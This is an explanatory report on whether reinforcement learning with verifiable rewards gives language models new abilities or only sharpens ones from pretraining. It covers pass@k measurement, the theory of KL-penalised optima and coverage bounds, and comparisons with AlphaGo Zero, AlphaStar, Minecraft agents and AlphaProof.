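# Whether reinforcement learning extends AI capabilities beyond what supervised training supplied

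## The stages of training and the claim that later stages only refine

A large language model assigns a probability to each token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) that could come next in a text. Developers train the model in stages. It first learns to predict and imitate existing text. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems itself and training makes the successful kinds of attempt more likely. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning only refines skills that the earlier stages supplied or can build skills the model did not have. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (October 2026) described the question as still under debate.

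### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

Pretraining comes first and usually takes the most computation. The model learns to predict each token in a very large and varied body of text from the tokens before it, so the text itself supplies the right answers. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) gives the objective as maximising the sum, over all positions t, of log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token. A model that gave the true token a probability of 0.5 scores −0.69 at that position, while one that gave it 0.01 scores −4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters to raise the total, which produces the base model.

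Mid-training keeps the same signal but changes the data. The term has no standard definition, but a workable one from *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) is a phase longer than fine-tuning and shorter than pretraining that mixes general data with more specialised material, such as code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions. In *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) documented every stage of a family of open models, which they pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens and mid-trained on 100 billion. They included instructions and "thinking traces" (written-out reasoning) in the mid-training data to prepare the model for later stages. They also call the model "base" after mid-training, so a base model in the published literature may already have been trained on a lot of worked reasoning.

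Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with worked responses. The model again learns to predict the next token, but the objective counts only the response tokens, so it in effect imitates the examples. Many developers then add preference tuning, which uses pairs of responses and shifts the model towards the better one in each pair.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs problems with checkable answers, but not worked solutions. *Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison et al., 2024) introduced the method under that name. It rewards the model only when a check confirms that its completion is correct. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a current example, compares mathematical answers with the known result and runs code against test cases, rewarding code only if it passes every test. That run began from a fine-tuned model, but others begin from a base model. This report calls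 either one the "starting model."

The earlier stages of training supply the correct next token at every position. In RLVR, the model writes its own attempt, which may be thousands of tokens long, and receives a single yes or no for the whole attempt. Most of the argument over what reinforcement learning can do starts from this difference.

### One step of RLVR on one problem

Suppose the problem is to find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 5. The answer is 1. A widely used algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), handles it as follows.

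The training program samples a group of rollouts, which are complete attempts at the problem, from the current model. If two of eight rollouts end with the correct answer, 1, a checker gives those two a reward of 1 and the other six a reward of 0, so the group's average is 0.25. The program then computes each rollout's advantage by subtracting the average from its reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards, here about 0.43. The successes get +1.73 and the failures −0.58. The program then changes the parameters slightly to make the tokens of the successful rollouts more probable and those of the failures less probable. *DéjàQ* (2026) explains that comparing each rollout with its own group removes the need for a second network to estimate how well the model should do. Many versions also subtract a penalty for drifting too far from a reference model.

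The checker in this example grades only the final answer. A rollout that reasons badly but answers 1 gets the full reward, and because there are five possible remainders, a random guess is right one time in five. Developers therefore prefer problems whose answers are hard to guess.

If all eight rollouts fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the problem teaches the model nothing in that step. When this happens at every step the result is a zero-reward barrier. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out the awkward consequence that the problems most in need of new reasoning patterns are the ones that provide no signal. (A problem on which all eight succeed provides none either, but there the model has little left to learn.)

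### Measuring what a model can reach

Accuracy on a single attempt does not separate a model that cannot solve a problem from one that solves it rarely. Researchers therefore use pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled attempts is correct. To estimate it, they draw n samples, with n at least as large as k, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. The fraction is the share of all possible k-sample subsets that contain only failures.

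With the eight rollouts above, n = 8 and c = 2. For k = 4, there are C(8, 4) = 70 subsets, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them contain no correct answer, so the estimate is 1 − 15/70, or about 0.79. For k = 1, it is 0.25, the plain success rate. The subset formula is unbiased. Calculating 1 − (1 − 0.25)⁴ from the observed success rate instead gives 0.68, and this method underestimates pass@k on average. Averaged over a benchmark, pass@k is the share of problems the model is expected to solve within k attempts.

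Pass@1 and pass@k can move in opposite directions. On a benchmark of two problems, a starting model might solve the first in 50% of attempts and the second in 2%, giving an average pass@1 of 0.26 and a pass@256 above 0.99. If the trained model solves the first problem in 95% of attempts and never solves the second, pass@1 rises to about 0.48 and pass@256 falls to 0.5. This is an example of sharpening, in which pass@1 rises while pass@k at large k falls, stays flat or rises only slightly. In expansion, pass@k rises at large k, so problems that were out of practical reach become solvable.

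In *What Broke & Why* (2026), reinforcement learning on the 14-billion-parameter model Qwen3-14B raised pass@1 by 2.1 percentage points but lowered pass@64 from 0.667 to 0.633. *KARL* (2026) reports the opposite pattern for a knowledge agent, using the best score among k attempts instead of a pass rate. The trained model's best of two attempts exceeded the starting model's best of sixteen. However, the starting model might still catch up at several hundred attempts, and sixteen is too few to rule that out.

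### Why "new capability" is ambiguous

*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) uses two simple operations on strings of five digits that illustrate the whole dispute. The operation f moves the first digit to the end, and g adds 3 to the first digit, dropping any carry. So g turns 48213 into 78213, and f turns 78213 into 82137. Suppose a model applies f and g correctly when asked for each separately, but has never produced a correct f(g(x)). If reinforcement learning gets it to do so, has the model gained a new capability?

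In a strict sense, reinforcement learning has not extended what language models can do. A language model gives every possible string some probability, however small, so the correct solution was always among its possible outputs. (Some sampling settings exclude the least probable tokens and so rule out certain strings, but this is a property of the settings, not the model.) By this standard nothing could count as new, since even random tokens would eventually produce a correct proof. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, the best-known study arguing that reinforcement learning only sharpens existing abilities, accept this and limit their claim to realistic numbers of attempts, such as 128 or 1,024.

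A model's abilities are more usefully judged by what it can do within a feasible number of attempts. Qu calls this "effective" support and notes that it depends on the sampling method and the budget. Suppose the model produces a correct f(g(x)) once in 100,000 attempts. With 64 rollouts, the chance of seeing even one success is about 0.06%, so a training run that relied on this one problem would almost certainly find nothing to reward. With 300,000 attempts, the chance is about 95%. Whether training "created" or "amplified" the ability therefore depends on which budget is used. With very large budgets, a model can also succeed by guessing, since a blind guess at five digits is right once in 100,000 attempts. Qu's checker therefore verifies every intermediate string as well as the last one.

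### Three versions of the prerequisite view

According to the prerequisite view, reinforcement learning depends on skills that earlier supervised stages supply. People who hold this view can mean quite different things by it.

The strong version of the claim is that reinforcement learning only increases how often a model produces complete solutions it could already produce. On this view, a model that gets f(g(x)) right once in fifty attempts may end up getting it right nine times in ten, but one that never gets it right in a large number of attempts will not learn to. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes this camp as treating all correct reasoning paths as latent in the base model, with reinforcement learning selecting among them. Evidence against the strong version would be a trained model regularly solving problems that its starting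 model failed in a large number of attempts, under the same sampling settings and with the reasoning checked for lucky guesses.

In the middle version, the component skills must come from earlier stages, but reinforcement learning can combine them into solutions that the starting model never produced. A model with both f and g can therefore learn f(g(x)), while a model with f alone cannot. Qu sets out the two measurements needed to test this, which are how often the model produces the complete solution and how often it carries out each operation when given the intermediate string and the operation's name. It would count against the middle version if reinforcement learning alone taught a model g when the model previously could not apply g even with that help. Such a result needs careful interpretation, since a low score on the isolated operation may only mean that the prompt was poor or that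 the model solves the task by another route. The middle version would also be weakened if models with both skills never learned to combine them, even when rewards were attainable, because it would then be no different in practice from the strong version. Experiments on composition, which a later section covers, test this directly.

Whether later training only refines a model depends partly on how finely one describes its skills. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that, for agents that use tools, the trained model's lead over the starting model widened as the number of attempts grew, which counts as expansion. The same study traced the gain to a reweighting of strategies that the starting model already had. The training therefore expanded the range of problems the model solved by refining its use of existing strategies. Both findings fit the middle version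 of the claim but not the strong version.

According to the weak version, reinforcement learning needs only some reachable reward to begin, and the starting model does not limit how far it can go. For example, a model might do f reliably but get g right only rarely, by accident. Rewarding those accidents makes g reliable, which brings f(g(x)) within reach, and then longer chains of operations, as each gain makes the next one findable. Learning where no attempt ever earned a reward would count against this view by showing that even its minimal condition is unnecessary. So would a ceiling, where runs with plentiful rewards, well-graded problems and long training still stall at a level set by the starting model. A ceiling is hard to establish because a stalled run may only reflect a weakness in the algorithm or the choice of problems.

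### What depends on the answer

The claim affects how developers should divide computing power among the stages of training. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, Ettinger and colleagues report that pretraining, mid-training and an extension to longer texts took about 47 days, and everything after took about 9. If the strong version is right, more reinforcement learning makes a model more reliable until it reaches the limit set by its earlier training, and further progress has to come from the earlier stages. If the weak version is right, longer runs on harder problems can continue to improve the model. Ettinger and colleagues did find that extending the reinforcement learning run improved their model, but every version predicts some improvement. In line with the middle version, Qu concludes that developers should judge mid-training by how well it prepares a model for reinforcement learning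 as well as by the benchmark scores it immediately produces.

The answer also bears on whether anyone can predict a model's later abilities from its earlier state, and the leading companies publicly disagree about this. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki argued that pretraining creates the capabilities and that methods like reinforcement learning "elicit" them. He proposed tracking log-perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, as a common gauge of progress. He conceded that nobody could have predicted which abilities would appear at which log-perplexity, and that step-by-step reasoning greatly raises capability without lowering perplexity.

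Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He agrees that loss helps to forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but stresses that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, yet score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores 137, below o1 and o3. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) infers from OpenAI's own curve that the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely after pretraining. For open-weight reasoning models, *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* (Ivanov, 2026) estimates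 that scores at a fixed perplexity rise 52% as fast as the open-weight frontier, with a 95% interval of 35% to 75%.

These numbers show that loss alone is a poor predictor of the finished model's performance, but they do not refute the strong version of the claim. Benchmark scores mostly reflect how well a model does in one attempt. If the starting model's good solutions were rare, sharpening would raise these scores a lot while loss stayed constant. Distinguishing sharpening from new capability would require pass@k at large k for the models before and after reinforcement learning.

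The versions imply different tests for a model before reinforcement learning begins, and different forecasts of sudden jumps. Under the strong version, an evaluator can sample the starting model many thousands of times on a dangerous task and treat the rare successes as a preview of what the trained model will do. Under the middle version, that preview is incomplete, so the evaluator must also identify the task's component skills and check whether the model has them. Under the weak version, neither test gives an upper limit on what the model could learn, so the evaluator has to keep testing during training.

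## What theory says reinforcement learning can reach

The zero-reward barrier follows from how GRPO computes the advantage. Theorists treat the model as a policy, π, which gives each possible response y to a problem x a probability π(y | x). Leaving aside refinements such as limits on the step size, a GRPO update moves the parameters in the direction

(1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | x),

where G is the number of rollouts in the group, Aᵢ is the advantage of rollout i, and ∇ log π(yᵢ | x) is the direction that most increases the log-probability of that rollout. When every rollout fails, no reward differs from the group's average, so every Aᵢ is zero and the sum vanishes. Some failed attempts may have come much closer than others, but this makes no difference to the update. Where the developer has added a penalty for drifting from a reference model, that penalty still moves the parameters, but only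 back towards the reference.

Suppose a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts. The chance that a group of 16 rollouts contains at least one success is 1 − 0.9999¹⁶, or about 0.16%, which is one group in 625. One run on a 32-billion-parameter model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) used 16 rollouts on each of 32 problems per step. If all 32 problems were this hard, only about one step in twenty would contain any success. But a lone success is weighted heavily, with an advantage of about 3.9 in a group of 16, compared with about −0.26 for each failure.

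A developer can keep sampling the same problem until a success appears. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the expected number of attempts needed to see at least one success and one failure as 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1, where p is the success rate. That is about 10 attempts when p is 0.1 and about 10,000 when p is 1 in 10,000. The training recipe in *DAPO* (2025) takes the cheaper course of discarding groups that are all correct or all wrong and filling the batch with other problems, so the hardest problems drop out. This can affect a large part of a training set. Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *POPE*, ran a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and it failed all 32 attempts on more than half of them. (The lead author is Yuxiao Qu, not the Qu who wrote *Primitives and Paths*.)

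### The optimum under a drift penalty

The barrier concerns whether training finds a success. A separate result describes where training would end if it found every success and ran to its optimum. The usual objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy π₀. The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over responses drawn from π, and it is zero when the two policies agree. The coefficient β sets how heavily drift counts. The policy that maximises this objective is

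π*(y) = π₀(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof, which *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets out, takes one step. Substituting π* into the objective turns it into β log Z − β KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is largest when π equals π*. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) reads the formula as an update of beliefs, with the starting policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

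The formula multiplies existing probabilities, so if π₀(y) is zero, π*(y) is zero too, however large the reward. The set of responses with non-zero probability, called the support, therefore cannot grow. This is the mathematical basis for the idea that reinforcement learning only reweights responses the model could already produce.

But reweighting can greatly raise a low success rate. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and β = 0.1, the probability of each correct solution is multiplied by e¹⁰, about 22,000, before normalisation. A success rate of 1 in 10,000 becomes 69%. Pass@256 on that problem rises from about 2.5% to nearly 100%, which counts as expansion even though the optimum only reweights existing solutions. The DeepSeek run used β = 0.001, for which the factor would have more than 400 digits, although GRPO's rescaling of rewards makes this comparison rough.

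The optimum also fails to explain why pass@k sometimes falls after training, a common sign of sharpening. *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, the optimum multiplies the probability of every correct solution by the same factor, which is never less than one, so pass@k cannot fall at any k. When pass@k does fall after a real run, the cause must be some way the run departed from the optimum. Finite sampling is a likely cause, because a correct solution that never appears in a sampled group gets no boost and loses probability as the solutions that did appear gain it.

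### What the coverage theorems prove

Wu and colleagues also state the central idea of the strong version as a theorem. If the starting model gives a correct solution a probability of exactly zero, it can never learn to produce that solution by training on its own samples. The trained model's pass@k therefore cannot exceed the starting model's in the limit of infinitely many attempts. They concede that the premise rarely holds, since language models assign almost no output a probability of exactly zero.

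They therefore replace zero with a small threshold, such as 1 in 10,000, and bound the probability that a single update can give to a solution below it:

γ + (1 − γ) · eᵇ · (τ + √(2δ)).

Here γ is the share of deliberate exploration, b is the strength of the reward weighting (the inverse of β above), τ is the threshold, and δ is a limit on the KL divergence between the current policy and the starting one. Wu and colleagues conclude that the probability stays negligible unless γ or τ is large, but their bound is less restrictive than that. With no exploration, b = 1, τ = 0.0001 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 0.38, which would allow a solution that started below the threshold to reach a probability of 38%. Bringing the bound under 0.1% would require δ to be below about 0.00000004. The theorem therefore restricts a policy that training has barely changed, but it places little restriction on one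 after a long run.

*Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) separately counts the responses an algorithm must draw from the model and the rewards it must request to learn a rare solution. It measures the starting model by its coverage coefficient, the largest ratio between the probability that the best policy gives a response and the probability that the starting model gives it. A high coefficient means poor coverage. If the best policy is nearly certain to produce a solution that the starting model produces once in 10,000 attempts, the coefficient is about 10,000.

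They prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm in their framework must draw a number of samples that grows in proportion to this coefficient, up to a cap set by β and the size of the model's feature space, unless it requests rewards for a sizeable fraction of all possible responses. The proof uses a problem with a single good response hidden among a great many. An algorithm can find that response either by searching through an exponential number of parameter settings or by sampling from the starting model until it appears. Even when coverage is poor, an algorithm that chooses carefully which responses to score can need few rewards.

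This result concerns the resources training needs, and it rests on strong simplifications. Foster and colleagues keep the model's internal features fixed and let training adjust only a final linear layer. Their hard case also has only one prompt, so there are no easier problems to learn from.

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) study best-of-N sampling, in which a checker picks the best of N responses from a model that never changes. They consider how often a target policy that does well on the task produces a response that the model is at least N times less likely to produce. They prove that this frequency, the coverage profile, determines how far best-of-N falls short of the target policy, so good coverage is both necessary and sufficient for best-of-N to do well. For GRPO and similar methods, they write only that some form of coverage "is thought to be necessary".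 The caution is justified because these methods update the model, so success on one problem can help with the next, which cannot happen in best-of-N.

Chen and colleagues' results also bear on whether loss predicts a finished model's ability. Next-token training reduces the KL divergence from the training data, which is the average of a log-ratio of probabilities. Coverage depends on the tail of that log-ratio's distribution. In their experiments on a graph-reasoning task, KL divergence kept falling during training while coverage sometimes got worse. Two models with equal loss can therefore differ in how often they produce the rare good responses that reinforcement learning needs.

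### Why a limit on one problem may not bind a network

A theorem about one problem applies to a whole training run only if learning on other problems doesn't change the success rate on that problem. In a neural network it usually does, because the same weights produce the answers to every problem.

Suppose a model is applying chains of the string operations f and g from *Primitives and Paths*, and it writes out the intermediate strings in only one attempt in 500. It solves a chain of five operations in 5% of the attempts where it writes them out and in none of the others, so its overall success rate on that chain is 1 in 10,000. Suppose also that writing out the strings raises its success rate on a chain of two operations from 30% to 90%. Training on short chains will then reward the habit. If the model comes to write out its strings every time, its success rate on the five-operation chain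 rises to 5% without any reward on that chain, and the share of groups of 16 attempts that contain a success rises from 0.16% to 56%.

Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, prove that a process like this can take a model from solving easy problems to solving hard ones. Their small transformer must apply a sequence of operations to a starting state, and it is rewarded only if the final state is right. One part of the network already performs each operation almost perfectly and stays fixed. The attention layer, which selects the operation to apply at each step, starts without favoring any operation and has to learn the order.

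In Huang and colleagues' analysis, when a model trains only on long sequences, the initial learning signal shrinks exponentially with sequence length. When lengths are mixed, the model learns the short sequences first, which makes the next length learnable because the same attention weights serve every length. If each length is a moderate multiple of the one before, such as double, the model progresses steadily from one length to the next. If the gaps are large, reward on the next length stays near zero for a long time and then climbs quickly. Until it climbs, training on the short problems continues to sharpen the attention weights, even though reward on those problems has stopped rising. Huang and colleagues saw both patterns when they trained models to multiply numbers of different lengths.

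Shared weights do not guarantee this kind of help. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026), in *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, analyse a model that uses one set of weights for all problems and still find a barrier. Each response is N tokens long with k choices per token, so a blind guess is right with probability 1/kᴺ. If the starting model gives the correct response a probability α well above that, the number of rewards needed for training grows roughly as 1/α. If the starting model is no better than guessing, training may need on the order of kᴺ rewards, which is 10²⁰ for ten choices and twenty tokens.

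The model needs far fewer rewards if a checker grades each token as the model writes it. In the worst case, the number of rewards then grows with N × k (200 in the same example), multiplied by a factor for how clearly the correct tokens stand out from the wrong ones. The model now needs only a reasonable chance of getting the next token right when the tokens before it are correct. Foster and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for algorithms that explore step by step.

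The two papers from 2026 are compatible because they make different assumptions about how problems relate. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that there is a collection of problems on which every algorithm of the kind they study fails. In such a collection, solving one problem can give almost no information about how to solve the others. Huang and colleagues assume that all their problems need the same skill at different lengths. Real training sets lie somewhere between these cases, and neither proof shows where.

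Qu and colleagues trained a model on 256 hard problems mixed with 256 that it already solved about 30% of the time. The share of hard problems solved rose faster at first than when the model trained on the hard problems alone, but it levelled off at a lower level. Mixing in still easier problems, which the model solved about 60% of the time, gave worse results. In a smaller test with one hard problem and one easy one, a closely related easy problem did less harm than an unrelated one but still slowed learning. Qu and colleagues attribute this to interference, in which updates favour problems that already earn rewards at the expense of those that do not. The theory of Huang and colleagues would predict a stall here, because the gap between a 30% success rate and one near zero is large, but it would not predict that easy problems do harm.

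### How far small updates can carry a policy

A model can also change greatly in which problems it solves while changing very little in its choice of each token. Raising the probability of success on a problem from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2 requires a KL divergence of at least 3.9, measured over whole responses. Spread over a response of 4,000 tokens, that minimum is about 0.001 per token.

The reference model may also change during training. In the DeepSeek run, the developers replaced it with the latest policy every 400 steps, so the penalty no longer measured distance from the starting model. With β = 1, one round of training to the optimum multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. If each round's result becomes the reference for the next, ten rounds multiply the odds by about 22,000, the same factor as a single round with β = 0.1. Qu and colleagues used no KL penalty by default.

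### Sharpening and discovery

Setlur and Kumar, who worked on *POPE*, argue in a blog post that reinforcement learning can either sharpen or discover, depending on how developers set it up. They expect sharpening when responses are short, the training problems are narrow and the reward depends only on the final answer. In these conditions, the easiest way to earn more reward is to repeat whatever has already succeeded. Each success makes the same solution more likely to appear and be rewarded again, while alternatives become less likely.

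In their account, discovery comes from chaining skills the model already has. Many models are better at checking an answer than at producing one. A rollout in which the model tries, checks and tries again is more likely to end with a correct answer, so training reinforces longer chains. These chains can become much longer than anything the starting model would normally write. For example, if each try succeeds 5% of the time and the model always recognises a correct answer, a rollout with twenty independent tries succeeds 64% of the time.

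This example also shows why longer reasoning alone doesn't settle whether a model has gained new capabilities. Twenty independent tries in one rollout are as likely to succeed as twenty separate attempts, so the starting model would match the result at pass@20. Chaining tries extends what the model can do only if later tries use what went wrong in earlier ones, or if the model combines partial results that no single short attempt would contain. Setlur and Kumar report a case that is harder to explain as repeated sampling. A model they trained with rewards for intermediate progress solved many problems on which its fine-tuned starting model had failed 256 times, while training on final answers alone rarely did so.

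### Which version the theory supports

Taken literally, the strong version holds only for solutions with a probability of exactly zero, so it rules out almost nothing. It holds in practice only if success on one problem does little to make another solvable, and the theorems don't establish whether that is true. They do show that, without help from other problems or from intermediate rewards, the number of attempts needed is roughly inversely proportional to the solution's probability.

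The middle version fits the theory better. Huang and colleagues show that a model that can reliably perform a single step can learn to combine many such steps from final rewards alone, if the training problems cover a suitable range of difficulty. But they build the single step into the network from the start, so they show that component skills can be enough without testing whether supervised training has to supply them.

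The weak version gets some support from the same sequence of increasing lengths, in which a model ends up able to do far more than it could at the start. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu's result on graded tokens holds even for a starting model that guesses at random. But it is weak evidence that reinforcement learning can do without supervision, because a checker that confirms each token of the only correct response reveals the solution piece by piece, much as a worked example would.

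The assumptions in these proofs have to be tested by experiment. The theory does not establish how much learning to solve one real problem helps with another, or whether ordinary training sets contain enough problems of intermediate difficulty for a model to progress from easy problems to hard ones. It also does not establish whether rewards given only at the end can teach a component skill that the starting model lacks.

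## Games and formal proofs: learning with and without human demonstrations

Developers of game-playing systems can train a system with and without the supervised stage and compare the results, which is rarely practical with language models. In the board game Go, a network that began with no skills learned to play with the help of search, from rewards given only at the end of each game. The video games StarCraft II and Minecraft and formal mathematics were harder to learn this way, and the difficulties show what human demonstrations contribute.

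### Go with and without human games

DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 international titles, at Go in March 2016. Its developers first trained a policy network, which gives each possible move a probability, to predict the moves of human experts. They then refined the network by reinforcement learning. A second network estimated who would win from a given position, and AlphaGo used both networks in a Monte Carlo tree search to look ahead during play.

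AlphaGo Zero (2017) used no human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, gave a single network random weights and had it play against itself. Before each move, the search ran 1,600 simulations and produced its own move probabilities, which were usually much better than the network's. Training then reduced the loss

(z − v)² − Σₐ πₐ log pₐ,

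where z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v is the network's prediction of z, and πₐ and pₐ are the probabilities that the search and the network give to move a. (The full loss also has a term that keeps the weights small.) The network thus learned to imitate its own search, and the improved network then made the next search stronger. In GRPO, by contrast, a model can only reinforce attempts that it sampled in full, and it gets no better target at each step.

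AlphaGo Zero's first run took about three days and 4.9 million games. After 36 hours, it overtook the version of AlphaGo that had beaten Lee, although the older program had trained for several months. After 72 hours, it won a match against the older program by 100 games to 0.

The match does not isolate the effect of removing human games, because AlphaGo Zero also had a better network. Silver and colleagues found that its newer type of layer added over 600 Elo rating points, and that merging the two networks into one added about 600 more. A player with a 200-point lead wins about 75% of games.

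DeepMind also trained a network of the same design as AlphaGo Zero's to predict expert moves. This network played better at first and remained better at predicting human moves, but the self-trained player beat it within the first 24 hours of training, which shows that self-play can surpass imitation alone. AlphaGo Master is a better test of imitation followed by reinforcement learning, because it used the same algorithm and network design as AlphaGo Zero but added human games and hand-built input features. Master had beaten top professionals 60–0 online. After 40 days of training and 29 million games of self-play, a larger AlphaGo Zero beat Master 89–11. Human games were therefore unnecessary for reaching Master's level, but Master's hand-built features make it hard to tell whether the human games held it back.

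The strong version of the prerequisite view fails here. If playing well means choosing one of the best 10 out of 200 legal moves, 100 times in a row, a random player would do it about once in 10¹³⁰ games, so no feasible amount of sampling from the starting network would have produced play like the final network's. The middle version also fails, because no earlier stage supplied the component skills. Silver and colleagues found that the network learned endgame technique, capturing races and standard corner sequences during self-play, and that it eventually came to favor corner sequences previously unknown to human players. It learned ladders, long capturing sequences that human beginners learn early, only much later in training.

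### What took the place of demonstrations

The weak version still holds, because the program could earn rewards from the first game. The rules of Go determine which moves are legal and who has won, so even a game between two random players produces a result that training can use. The set of moves is also small, at most 362 per turn including passing.

Self-play then keeps the success rate near 50% however weak or strong the network is, because the network plays a copy of itself and one side wins each game. At that rate, it takes three games on average to see both a win and a loss. Against Lee Sedol, a random network would have lost every game and met the zero-reward barrier. In self-play, the opponent improves along with the network, so the difficulty rises without anyone having to prepare a sequence of problems from easy to hard.

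Playing against an evenly matched opponent is not always enough for a player to improve. In StarCraft II, players control hundreds of units, and early choices about what to build bring little immediate feedback from combat. Strategies can also beat each other in a cycle, as in rock-paper-scissors, so a player can keep winning half its games without getting better overall.

DeepMind's StarCraft program, AlphaStar, relied on human games throughout. According to *AI in Human-computer Gaming* (2021), its developers began with 971,000 replays from the top 22% of players. They conditioned the policy on the first 20 buildings and units in a human game, which gave it an opening to follow. They also used a KL term to keep its actions close to human ones. Google DeepMind (2019) reported that the agent trained only by imitation won 95% of its games against the built-in "Elite" opponent, which plays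 at about the level of a human gold-league player.

*AI and Wargaming* (2020) reports that reinforcement learning then took AlphaStar above 99.8% of ranked human players. To deal with narrow strategies that opponents could exploit, the developers trained a league of agents against one another for 14 days, with up to 200 years of play for each agent. Reinforcement learning therefore raised AlphaStar from gold level to the top ranks, after imitation had given it a competent start and a guide to exploration.

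### Minecraft

Minecraft has no opponent matched to the player's level, and a valuable item may require thousands of correct actions. At OpenAI, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) compared reinforcement learning with and without pretraining in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*. Their agent had ten minutes to make a diamond pickaxe, which usually takes a proficient player more than twenty minutes. It earned a reward for each item along the way, starting with wooden logs.

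The agent trained from random weights earned almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably. It controlled the game with a mouse and keyboard at 20 actions a second, and cutting a log takes 60 attack actions in a row. If a player already facing a tree attacked at random half the time, it would succeed with probability (1/2)⁶⁰, or about once in 10¹⁸ tries. Even if each of the run's roughly 14 billion frames had begun a new try, the chance of getting a single log would have been about one in 80 million.

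Baker and colleagues pretrained another agent on 70,000 hours of online Minecraft videos, using a second model to infer the players' key presses and mouse movements. This agent could collect logs and make a crafting table, but it got no further in the game's sequence of tools. Reinforcement learning then took it as far as mining iron ore and building furnaces, where it stalled. The videos included players smelting iron, but Baker and colleagues think the agent was so unlikely to do this, even with the materials in hand, that it never succeeded during training.

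Baker and colleagues solved the problem with more imitation, fine-tuning the pretrained agent on videos of the early game that it had already seen. This alone led the agent to make 2.5 times as many crafting tables but produced no new behaviours. But after reinforcement learning, it made an iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, found diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal managed 57%, 15% and 12%.

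This result counts against the strong version, because reinforcement learning produced a long sequence of actions that the starting agent had not shown in testing. It fits the middle version well, because the videos supplied many of the component skills and a reward for each item let the agent join them one at a time. Without a penalty for drifting from the pretrained policy, the agent learned to make the first few items and then stopped progressing, probably because it lost the skills needed for later items before they could earn a reward.

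An agent called DreamerV3 later collected diamonds without any human data (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*). One of its networks learned to predict what would happen in the game, and another learned to choose actions by practising inside those predictions. The agent found diamonds within 100 million steps in all ten training runs. Each run used one graphics processor for about nine days, whereas Baker and colleagues had used 720 for about as long on pretraining alone.

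However, DreamerV3 had an easier version of the task. Hafner and colleagues let it craft an item with a single action, whereas the OpenAI agent had to drag items around a menu. They also made blocks break faster, because a policy that picks actions at random cannot learn to hold a button down for hundreds of steps. These changes removed the obstacle that had made logs unreachable. In this setting, several older algorithms also got as far as an iron pickaxe without human data. The interface therefore explains much of the difference from the OpenAI result, and DreamerV3's method explains the last step to diamonds.

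That last step also remained unreliable. An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), reports a success rate of 0.4% of episodes at the end of training. Like the OpenAI agent, DreamerV3 received a separate reward for each of the 12 items up to and including the diamond. Its results show that a learner can do without demonstrations if the first reward is easy to reach and later ones follow in manageable steps.

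DreamerV3's performance came mostly from learning to predict its observations, and much less from learning to predict rewards. The first objective resembles that of pretraining, although the agent collected the data itself. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) describes a successor that returned to recorded gameplay and obtained diamonds in Minecraft without interacting with the game during training.

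### Formal proofs

AlphaProof brought similar methods to mathematics. It follows AlphaZero, a general version of AlphaGo Zero that reached superhuman strength in Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how AlphaProof writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a program checks every step. The network proposes tactics, which are short pieces of text that each advance the proof, and a tree search tries sequences of them.

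Lean has exact rules, as Go does, but a tactic can be any string of text, and random text is almost never a valid tactic. Hubert and colleagues therefore pretrained the network on about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics. They then fine-tuned it on about 300,000 pairs of proof states and tactics from human-written proofs, which taught it Lean's syntax and common proof steps. They call pretraining an essential foundation but report no run without it.

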